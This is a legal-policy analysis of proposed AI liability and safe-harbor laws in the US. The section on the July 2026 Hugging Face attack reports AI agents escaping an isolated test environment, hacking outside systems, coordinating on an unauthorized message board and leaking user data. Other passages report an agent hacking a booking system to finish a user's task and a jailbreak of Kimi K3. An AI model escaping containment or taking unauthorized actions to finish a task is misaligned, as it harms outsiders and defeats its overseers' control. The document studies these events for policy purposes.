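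It is unclear how much state law the draft would preempt. Senator Marsha Blackburn had criticized colleagues who wanted to limit state AI laws without a federal one. In her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she called that approach "AI amnesty" and promised "one federal rulebook" instead. But the draft preserves generally applicable state law, including common law, and Barnes & Thornburg advises clients not to assume that they can stop complying with state AI rules. If the firm is right, tort suits in state courts would largely survive, and the draft would not end the "50-state patchwork", as Davis had praised it for doing.

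### Who is against it, and why

The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* that Hawley's two bills would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools that could otherwise go toward keeping America's lead in AI. It also noted that free speech protection for AI companies is unsettled. In Shavell's model, the van company should pay for the safer route, so the cost of precautions is not an objection by itself. Reason's argument also requires Ball's claim that courts would demand precautions that cost more than they save.

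The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank where Ball is a senior fellow, objects to Blackburn's new federal product claim. The foundation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) calls the claim a departure from American legal tradition, since even federal courts have normally applied state law in such cases. Congress has changed product liability before, but its 1998 law on implant suppliers protected defendants. The foundation praised the requirement that foreign developers appoint an American agent, because suing Chinese developers is slow and difficult.

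That provision weakens one Republican argument against liability. At the 2026 hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. "What we don't want to do is fall behind China," Ernst said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Under the AI LEAD Act, a Chinese developer would face the same liability in the American market, and American businesses that used its models could have to pay in its place. This might even favor American labs at home. The argument is stronger abroad, because an American lab would pay damages out of money that a rival selling mainly in China could spend on research.

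The White House has leaned the other way from the start. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws conflicting with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Leake & Andersson noted that the order did not mention product liability, so it was unclear whether the administration would support the AI LEAD Act. The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress for broad preemption and a "light-touch" approach, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). The day before Hawley's hearing in September, Trump announced voluntary safety commitments from AI executives, which he called "morally binding".

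Open opposition to liability is harder to find among Democrats in Congress, but many of them give priority to regulation. At the hearing they concentrated on mandatory standards and reviews. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spent the autumn negotiating with two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, over a bill on catastrophic risk. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue for a breach of that duty or whether state tort claims would survive. If neither were the case, supporters of liability would lose more from this bill than they would gain from the AI LEAD Act.

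### Voters and votes

Recent polling shows that AI matters to voters, but not that they want more lawsuits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which a majority said that AI and data centers mattered a great deal to their vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% called them a "crucial or major factor", probably in the same poll. A voter worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried about chatbots. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers, which suggests that many were worried about electricity bills.

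A poll on whether AI companies should pay for harm would need careful wording, because most people would probably agree that whoever causes harm should pay. Members of Congress disagree about whether a company that was careful should still have to pay, and whether federal law should override state law on that question.

Democrats won both chambers in November. If they stay united, they will have at least 259 votes in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster. They would need four Republican senators to pass a liability bill. Overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Hawley was the only Republican sponsor PRIA listed for the AI LEAD Act.

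Business support could make it easier to win votes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked the new Congress for AI liability rules, incident reporting and the power to stop dangerous models. Crowell & Moring expects interest in two bills that would make companies liable when AI agents hack someone: Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Those bills cover fewer harms than the AI LEAD Act, so Republicans worried about China may find them easier to support.

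## Immunity in exchange for disclosure or audits: the RISE Act, Illinois SB 3444 and California SB 813

Unlike the AI LEAD Act, which would make AI developers easier to sue, three other bills from 2025 and 2026 proposed making them harder to sue, but only if they met certain conditions, such as publishing safety information or passing an outside audit. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbor. Supporters hope companies will take precautions to earn the protection, without an agency ordering them to. None of the three safe harbors has become law, although California enacted one of the bills after removing its safe harbor.

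### The RISE Act leaves the professional to pay

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would protect developers from civil suits over their models' errors, but only when a licensed professional was using the model to serve a client (PolicySoup, *RISE Act of 2025*). In return, a developer would have to publish information about how it trained and evaluated the model and the specifications it built the model to follow (VentureBeat, 2025).

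Doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers would keep their ordinary duty to check the model's answers and stand behind their advice. Senator Cynthia Lummis says in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill is not "blanket immunity". She has a point, because the shield would not affect most current lawsuits. Adam Raine was not a professional's client, and neither were the victims of the Florida State shooting.

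The shield can leave an injured person unable to recover damages. Suppose a doctor asks a model for a drug dose, and the model gives a wrong answer that a careful doctor would not have caught. The patient loses $3 million in care and earnings. She cannot win a malpractice suit, because the doctor was careful, and she cannot sue the developer, because it published the required documents. Drug makers have a similar protection in most states, where a company that properly warns doctors does not have to warn patients too. But that rule covers only warnings, so a patient can still sue over a badly made drug.

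The best argument for the RISE Act is that doctors would push developers to make safer models, as Galasso and Luo's patent study suggests they might. But each doctor sees only her own patients. If a model makes the same mistake for a thousand doctors, the developer is best placed to notice the pattern, and immunity would give it less reason to look for it.

AIP's tracker page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, copied in April 2026, lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

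### Illinois SB 3444: immunity that starts at 100 casualties

The RISE Act concerns professionals' everyday errors, while Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, concerns disasters. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, proposed the bill in February 2026. Under it, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing.

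A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". It must also have happened in one of two ways:

- Someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acted without meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it.

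To earn the protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. The protocol would summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would worry it, how it reduces the risk and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The report would summarize the test results and the developer's response to them. The developer would also have to follow its protocol before releasing the model. But the bill sets no minimum tests and does not require the model to pass any, and the developer may redact trade secrets.

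SB 3444's exception for recklessness is narrow. It applies to a developer that knows about a serious risk and ignores it, but the bill would have protected one that was only careless, for example by failing to look for the risk.

Under this threshold, a lab can owe less for a worse disaster. Suppose an AI agent, acting alone, breaks into a hospital network's computers and switches off its ventilators. The lab followed its published protocol, but had carelessly left out a test that would have revealed the danger. If 99 patients die and nobody else is seriously hurt, the families can sue the lab for negligence. If each family's loss is $4 million and the chance of winning is 50%, the lab can expect to pay $198 million. If a 100th patient dies, it owes nothing. The ARCH Act, by contrast, imposes strict liability starting at 100 deaths.

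A company worth $2 trillion could pay for a $50 billion attack, but SB 3444 would have removed its reason to worry about one unless a court found the company reckless. Defenders of the bill could argue, as Trout does for capping damages, that no company can pay for the worst disasters, but that argument doesn't apply to an attack of this size.

SB 3444 also requires little in return for immunity. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish similar documents, and SB 3444 treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework. The largest labs might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois with documents they already had to write for California. A developer would not need either document for a new model if it could not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially in capabilities or risk from one it had already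 evaluated. That could exempt the kind of routine update that caused the overdoses in the earlier hospital example.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The agreement must let the government release information about its evaluations, but the government does not have to release any. Trump administration officials have reportedly told the federal testing center to stop publishing its assessments, so a lab could meet this condition without the public learning anything.

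OpenAI testified in favor of the bill. PPC Land (2026) describes this as a shift for the company, which had mostly been on the defensive against restrictive bills, and reports that critics thought the bill unusually permissive. Opponents cited a poll in which 90% of respondents rejected exempting AI companies from liability. Most people would probably reject an exemption if the question did not mention what companies had to do to earn it, so the poll is better evidence of how hard the bill would be to defend in an election than of what voters think of granting immunity on those conditions.

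Illinois SB 3444 never reached a committee vote. The Senate extended its deadline several times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

That same month, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker later signed. The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that it requires outside audits from 2028 and that only the attorney general can enforce it, so victims cannot sue under it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law.

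### Ball's market for regulators

Unlike the RISE Act and SB 3444, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would require someone outside the company to judge whether its precautions are good enough. Ball proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of them to audit it once a year. While the developer held a certificate, victims could not sue it in tort for harm that users caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew the certificate.

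Ball defends the shield by comparing AI to other technologies that almost everything else depends on. If a swindler uses the telephone to cheat thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He argues that AI can be misused in even more ways, because every human wrong involves intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water makes its drinkers as intelligent as humans, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything the drinkers do afterwards. He thinks the usual practice of limiting liability to foreseeable harm would not help much, because it would be hard to say what the maker of human-level intelligence could not foresee.

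The comparison has a weakness, because an AI company trains its model to answer some requests and refuse others. A phone company carries whatever its customers say, and the seller of the spring water cannot stop a murderer from using it. Ball himself notes that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas developers would join his system by choice.

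His proposed protection from liability is narrower than the one in Illinois SB 3444. It would not cover a developer whose model escaped from the company's computers and defrauded strangers, and it would not affect claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes. SB 3444 would protect a developer from suits over a crime that its model committed on its own.

Ball prefers several private bodies to one agency because he expects competition to keep costs down and expects private bodies to adopt new technology, including AI systems that test other AI systems, faster than government does. He also thinks open-weight developers could have a body with standards that suit them, and that the bodies could pass safety information between rival labs that worry about antitrust law. Much of this comes from a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark on "regulatory markets". Clark is a co-founder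 of Anthropic, which such a system would cover.

Ball names several ways his system could fail:

- **Developers could flock to the most lenient body.** If the commission found that a body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's license, and every developer with that body's certificate would lose protection. Ball calls this a blunt instrument.
- **The bodies could grow too close to the industry.** They would need staff from the labs, some of whom would still own shares. He suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and limiting their share of the staff.
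- **Politicians could load the system with other goals.** He would therefore give the commission strong powers over licenses but no general power to write rules.

He also admits that corruption, excessive caution, inertia and needless complexity could ruin it, and that clever design cannot fully prevent them.

Lawmakers could offer certified developers weaker protection. Ball suggests, for example, limiting full protection to accidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage. Above that amount, courts could presume that a certified developer had been careful, and victims could try to prove otherwise. Lawmakers could also apply this presumption to every claim, though Ball expects that fewer companies would then take part.

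Ball's own draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), does not offer immunity in exchange for disclosure or audits. Ball states that tort law's duty of reasonable care suits fast-changing AI better than fixed regulations or licenses. Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish safety frameworks, and some chatbot makers would have to publish rules for how their models should behave. For three years, states could not impose new duties on how developers build and release models in four areas, including discrimination and mental health. General state laws, including tort law, would still apply.

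Under the draft, courts would consider how a developer distributed its model and who controlled it when it caused harm. That might help a developer that had published its model's weights, since it could not control the copies. But the draft creates no new defense and no presumption either way. It would protect companies from differing state rules, but not from claims by injured people.

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

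When it appeared in 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 closely resembled Ball's proposal. The state attorney general would have approved private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI developers, audited them and withdrawn certificates from those that broke the rules.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, a certified developer could have used its certificate as an affirmative defense in suits over personal injury or property damage, unless the developer's intentional misconduct caused the harm. An affirmative defense defeats a claim even if the victim proves everything normally required. This defense was broader than Ball's because it was not limited to misuse and did not exclude recklessness.

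The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 813 called the bill's legal protection an "immunity shield" and added that its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his paper, though he wrote that its views were his alone. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom agree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* warned lawmakers against deciding too early which rules should exist and who should certify that companies follow them.

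By late May 2025, SB 813's defense had been reduced to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, according to a copy of the bill from the legislation tracker Plural Policy. A year later, the bill contained no protection from lawsuits. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, would have set up a state commission to write two levels of standards, one for obeying the law and a higher one for best practice.

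The trade association TechNet opposed this version because it thought companies would face conflicting definitions of good practice in different states. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could understand AI in medicine, finance and every other field. The committee responded with several amendments, including one on how courts should treat an audit.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, has neither the commission nor the higher standard. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and lose that status. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

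The final law contains neither the immunity nor the presumption, and it does not require any developer to undergo an audit. It deals with lawsuits mainly in one sentence, which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. This is close to ordinary tort law, since a developer can show a jury that it was audited, and the victim can argue that the audit was poor or that the company ignored its findings. The law also says that failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

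### One attack at two developers

A hypothetical attack shows what each version of the exchange would do. A criminal gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to wipe the computers of 2,000 small businesses. Each loses $100,000, for a total of $200 million. The police never find him. The developer could have cut the chance of such an attack from 2% to 1% a year by buying a monitoring system for $500,000 a year, but did not.

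The certifier's standard does not mention monitoring. Without a certificate, the developer would have a 50% chance of losing a negligence suit. That figure and the other chances in the table are invented.

| What the certificate does | Victims' chance of winning | Developer can expect to pay after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the developer has none | 50% | $100 million |
| Counts as evidence of care (SB 813 as signed) | 45% | $90 million |
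| Creates a presumption of care (SB 813 in May 2025) | 20% | $40 million |
| Bars the claim (Ball's full version, or SB 813's early defense) | 0% | Nothing |

The RISE Act would not protect either developer, because the criminal was not a professional serving a client. SB 3444 would not protect them, because the damage is below $1 billion.

The certificate also affects whether the attack happens. Without one, the developer faces a 2% chance each year of a suit that costs it $100 million on average, or an expected $2 million a year. If courts treat monitoring as reasonable care, spending $500,000 on a monitoring system saves the developer nearly all of that, so it buys the system. If the certificate creates a presumption of care, the expected cost of suits falls to $800,000 a year, which is more than the system costs, so the developer still buys it. If the certificate gives full protection,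 monitoring saves the developer nothing, so it doesn't buy the system and the chance of an attack stays at 2%.

A good certifier would solve this problem by requiring certified developers to buy the monitoring system. If an attack happened anyway, the victims would receive nothing, but they would also receive nothing under a negligence rule that worked perfectly. The full shield therefore hurts victims most when the certifier's standard is too low or out of date.

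Standards can go out of date quickly. At the pace Trout and colleagues report, the length of tasks that agents can complete grows eightfold between annual audits. A jury could ask whether a company should have noticed a new danger seven months after an audit, but a developer with full protection would only need to avoid gross negligence until the next one.

### Is the exchange worth it?

Certification has some advantages over waiting for lawsuits. A company knows in advance what the law expects, whereas the OpenAI cases may not produce an appeals ruling until 2029. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument for letting compliance reduce later penalties also supports certification. Ball worries that a single bad ruling could delay American AI companies by months while they compete with China.

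Protection from suits also weakens the incentive negligence law gives labs not to look for risks. Under Ball's system, the lab has to run the tests the certifier requires, and the results are less likely to be used against it. SB 813 as signed may strengthen the incentive not to look, because audits are voluntary and bring no protection, while a critical report could help a plaintiff. Some companies will still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers, but a company that expects a critical report has a reason to avoid being audited.

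Captured certifiers are a harder problem than Ball acknowledges. SB 813 lets a certifier accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but a certifier that gives a harsh report can still lose the client next year. Ball relies on the threat of revoking a lenient certifier's license. In the example, a developer that loses its certificate can buy the monitoring system for the $500,000 a year it had been saving, and the victims of later attacks would struggle to show that it was careless. The threat would be much stronger if revocation also let victims sue over earlier attacks, but Ball does not specify this. California's early bill would not have allowed such suits if the model was certified when the injury happened.

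Revocation would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong. If most of the industry used the same certifier, the commission would probably hesitate to remove protection from all of them at once. Fear of a damaged reputation might do more to keep certifiers honest, as Ball expects, because banks and hospitals will want suppliers with a credible certificate.

There may not be enough good certifiers. In a letter the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They were opposing a bill on auditors, so they had a reason to emphasize this, but Illinois also delayed its audit requirement until 2028. In a field this new, a certifier may check that the lab has the right documents because it does not know how to check that the model is safe. A certificate that bars lawsuits is riskier in these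 conditions than one a jury can disregard.

The full shield is hardest to justify to the victims. The 2,000 businesses had no say in the developer's choice of certifier. Other American laws that limit suits often provide another source of money, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear accidents. Ball points out that only about half of what tort defendants pay reaches victims, while the federal program that replaced most vaccine lawsuits delivers about 85%. At those rates, paying the businesses their $200 million would cost about $400 million through the courts and $235 million through a fund. But his proposal has no fund, so the businesses would avoid legal fees but receive no compensation. Compulsory insurance would not help either, because the company would have no liability for it to cover.

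A fund could pay the victims, but like an insurer, it would restore the developer's incentive only if it charged more for riskier models. In the example, the expected harm is $4 million a year without the monitoring system and $2 million with it, so a fund that charged those amounts would give the developer a reason to buy the system.

Legislators may not need to offer immunity to get audits. Illinois mandated audits for the largest developers without SB 3444's shield, and the company that had testified for the shield supported the mandate. A federal discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan would also require those developers to hire licensed auditors to check their compliance and risk management. Immunity makes more sense in exchange for something a legislature cannot simply require, such as joining a compensation fund in a state where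 mandatory contributions have no chance of passing.

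## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and the liability bills that followed

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unauthorized message board to coordinate it.

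OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes the company calling this "the most severe activity of this kind" that it had found in its models. OpenAI mainly blames a research model used only internally, and says the models resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Nobody seems to have told the agents to attack another company.

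OpenAI has also notified "dozens of third parties" about what its agents did. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, took over a German wiki to exchange messages, and got into a nonpublic Australian government health portal.

### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face would not face several of the usual obstacles to suing a frontier lab. OpenAI built the model, ran it and supervised the test, so it cannot blame a user or a firm that modified the model. It has admitted its agents' role and can pay for damage of this size. Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI was legally at fault and that the attack cost it money.

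The attack alarmed many people, but the provable loss may be small. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading labs had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. After a break-in, a company can mostly claim for investigators, engineers' time and lost business. In a hypothetical case, a platform like Hugging Face that spent $2 million on investigation and repairs and lost $1 million of sales could claim about $3 million.

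| Rule | Main obstacle | What the platform could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law | OpenAI did not mean to break in | Probably nothing |
| Negligence | Proof of carelessness; limits on purely financial loss | Up to $3 million |
| Products liability | OpenAI had not sold the research model | Probably nothing |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | No court has applied it to AI, and it covers physical harm | Probably nothing |
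| Rhode Island's 2025 bill, if it had passed | Few | Probably $3 million |
| ARCH Act, if a state had adopted it | The damage is too small | Nothing |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue a person who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. The platform easily meets that minimum, but it would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

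Negligence does not require intent. The agents' escape is some evidence that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and Ramakrishnan's proposal to send such cases to a jury without further proof of carelessness would help the platform. But American courts usually do not award negligence damages for purely financial loss to a stranger. The platform would have to argue that the agents damaged its property, and courts disagree about whether altering data counts as property damage.

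Strict liability might not solve this. The Restatement's rule on abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm to people or tangible property, so even a judge who accepted Weil's view of AI training might not award the cost of investigators. A strict liability statute meant to apply to hacking by AI agents would therefore have to explicitly cover financial loss.

The Rhode Island bill fits this case best. A person who broke into the platform's servers would have committed a tort, and no user or other company intended the attack. The bill would let a court presume that the agents had the same intent as a human intruder, and the platform would not have to show that OpenAI was careless.

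### Was it a near miss?

Three state lawmakers, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, called the agents' behavior a "warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Weil's punitive damages are meant for such events, and they depend more on the catastrophe a company risked than on its victim's losses.

Suppose the tests carried a 5% chance of the $3 million break-in and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. If the same precautions would have reduced both risks in proportion, the platform would receive $2 billion in punitive damages under Weil's formula. At a 9-to-1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, it could collect at most $27 million in punitive damages. The company's expected punitive damages would then be $1.35 million, a little over 1% of the expected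 disaster cost it should be counting.

OpenAI's other incidents change this calculation. A lab whose agents harm dozens of outsiders in a year should expect to pay some damages every year. If OpenAI should have expected $10 million of ordinary harm in total, the platform's $3 million loss is 30% of that, so the platform's share of the $100 million is $30 million. That is ten times its loss, close to what the Supreme Court might allow. Weil's approach works only if near misses are common, and for this kind of failure they seem to be.

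But the two sides would disagree about what the attack revealed. A plaintiff could say that a system willing to attack a stranger to finish a task is misaligned in a way that could one day cause a catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that the agents were taking a shortcut on a hard problem, which is a long way from causing a disaster. Frequent incidents with agents that get caught also reveal little about a more capable system that avoids getting caught, which was Trout's main worry.

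### Victims with little to gain from a lawsuit

Most of the other victims lost much less than a company like Hugging Face. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else, who could perhaps claim the price of a class. A volunteer who spent a weekend cleaning up a wiki might also fall short of the $5,000 minimum in the federal hacking law.

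In these cases, Shavell's theory predicts too little deterrence because nobody loses enough to sue. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) describes liability for AI agents as a "stick" that deters harm and compensates victims. When losses are this small, liability may do neither unless many victims can sue together or a public official sues for them.

Plaintiffs other than Hugging Face filed two suits over OpenAI's agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued under California's computer crime law and its unfair competition law. It argues that OpenAI cannot escape responsibility by saying "an AI did it". OpenAI replies that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. LASST may have trouble showing that it has the right to sue, because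 the computer crime law gives a civil claim to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data, and a private plaintiff under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property.

Florida avoids that problem because its attorney general can sue without having suffered a loss. The state's complaint against OpenAI and Altman alleges that developers were looking into tens of thousands of cases in which their products had bypassed guardrails or escaped from test environments. Florida mainly wants restrictions on OpenAI's conduct, so its suit could change how the company tests agents even if Hugging Face receives no money.

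OpenAI's reaction probably cost it more than any of these victims could collect, because holding back a flagship model even briefly could easily cost it more than $3 million in revenue. These damages therefore seem unlikely to have been the main reason for its caution, though fear of larger suits later may have contributed.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On October 1, 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to extend the federal hacking law to AI agents. According to MeriTalk, the bill sets rules for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them.

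| | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Runs an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Fails to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| Mental state | Runs the agent knowingly; the agent causes the damage "recklessly" | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Consequences | Criminal and civil liability | Criminal and civil liability |

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offense.

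*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability, and Hawley did tell the hearing that a company whose faulty product hurts people has to pay. His bill is milder, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, however much damage its agent did. That makes the developer rule close to negligence. The bill also differs from the outline Hawley gave in a newspaper article two days before the announcement, which referred to companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, whereas the bill's phrase "had reason to know" also covers a company that should have noticed the risk and did not.

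That is a low bar for a crime, since criminal law seldom punishes ordinary carelessness. Murphy says executives could "face prison time", and prison can deter someone who would not fear a fine the company could easily pay. But an engineer who might go to prison for misjudging a safeguard has a strong reason to avoid working on dangerous capabilities, including testing for them.

OpenAI would have been both operator and developer in the Hugging Face case. It knowingly ran the agents, and a company that tests advanced models could hardly claim it had no reason to know they could hack. The dispute would be over whether its supposedly isolated environment was a reasonable safeguard, which a negligence jury would also have to decide. The bill would still help Hugging Face, because the hacking law already counts the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in as a loss, so a court would not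 have to decide whether altered data is damaged property.

A clause in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that bars civil suits for the negligent design of software could block most of this benefit. Unless Hawley and Murphy's bill repeals or overrides that clause, developers will argue that a claim over missing safeguards is a negligent design claim.

The bill's penalties may also be too small for a near miss. Under current federal law, a company convicted of a felony can be fined up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. For a $3 million loss, that is $6 million. Hawley has said he wants higher criminal penalties, but they would have to depend on something other than the victim's loss to reflect the danger of a catastrophe. Attempt liability can cover attacks that fail, but it normally requires an intention to commit the crime, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had.

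### Whose intention counts?

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, said at a Senate hearing the day before the bill's announcement that it is hard under current law to hold anyone responsible when an agent commits a computer crime that no person intended (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, in Chinese).

The law firm Dickinson Wright thinks that blaming the software is already a weak defense. The American Law Institute's guidance on agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honor its chatbot's wrong answer about fares. But the Air Canada case was about careless advice. Treating an AI agent as a tool establishes who was using it, but not whether that person meant to break into a server.

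Lawyers could instead treat the agent like an employee, whose employer pays for the employee's torts. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this doctrine applies only if the employee has committed a tort. Strictly speaking, an AI system cannot commit one, because it has no legal duties to break. The Rhode Island bill avoids the problem by treating the AI system's conduct as if a person had done the same thing. The institute's article cautions that such a fiction could hide real differences between people and AI systems, and favors letting courts reason about what AI systems should do in their own right.

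Statutes have solved a similar problem in contract law. Nearly every state has adopted a uniform law under which an "electronic agent" can bind the company using it to a deal that no person reviewed. Legislators could similarly treat an agent's break-in as a company's own act for damages. Doing so for criminal punishment is much harder to justify because it would punish someone for an intention that nobody had.

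The operator rule could make ordinary users criminals, depending on what "knowingly" covers. The Australian in the fitness class story knowingly ran an agent that allegedly hacked a booking system. If "knowingly" refers only to running the agent, he could be guilty of a crime. If he must also know that the agent is likely to hack, he would not be, and neither would most businesses whose agents misbehave without warning. Hawley's outline supports the second reading, because it refers to users who deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes.

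Developers would face uncertainty about what counts as a reasonable safeguard. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the hearing that agents act so quickly and so often that people frequently cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A court would have to decide whether such monitoring is reasonable in a field with few settled practices. Frazier raises the same objection to the word "reasonable", but here the penalty could include prison.

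### Criminals and modified models

Some users direct an agent to do wrong. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the hearing about an AI model that had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility. If the police can find the attacker, existing law covers him because he had the necessary intent, but what the developer owes is a harder question.

The Rhode Island bill would excuse the developer if the user intended the harm. Hawley and Murphy's bill would not excuse a developer that had reason to know of the agent's hacking ability and lacked reasonable safeguards. This closes a gap in Weil's narrower bill, although a developer could still argue that the criminal, not the missing safeguard, caused the damage.

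Open-weight models make that rule hard to apply. 葉 writes that users can remove a model's restrictions when they run it on their own hardware, and reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and weapons. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. They argue that these models strengthen defenses and transparency, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts.

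If a reasonable safeguard has to survive deliberate modification, nobody could safely publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking. If it only has to work on the day of release, a developer can comply with a safeguard that it knows someone will remove within a week. A sensible rule would probably depend on how much a model could do without its safeguards, so that developers could publish models that are weak at hacking but would have to keep strong ones on their own servers. Legislators could also treat a person who removes the safeguards as a developer, but that person may be anonymous or have little money. An American judgment would also be hard to enforce against Moonshot.

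### Contracts that move the cost to customers

While senators try to hold developers responsible, at least one large provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Dickinson Wright does not name the provider in describing these terms.

Suppose a florist's AI agent, while arranging deliveries, breaks into a courier company's system to get a better slot, and the courier loses $200,000. The courier never agreed to the AI provider's terms, so it can still sue the provider. But it may find the florist easier to sue, since the florist chose the agent and gave it the task. If the florist pays, the provider's terms may stop the florist from recovering anything from the provider. The florist's insurer may also refuse to pay, because many business policies now exclude AI claims.

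The florist could have limited the agent's access to its own accounts, so it makes sense for the florist to bear some of the loss. But if the contract makes the florist bear all of it, the provider has less reason to fix the flaw for its other customers.

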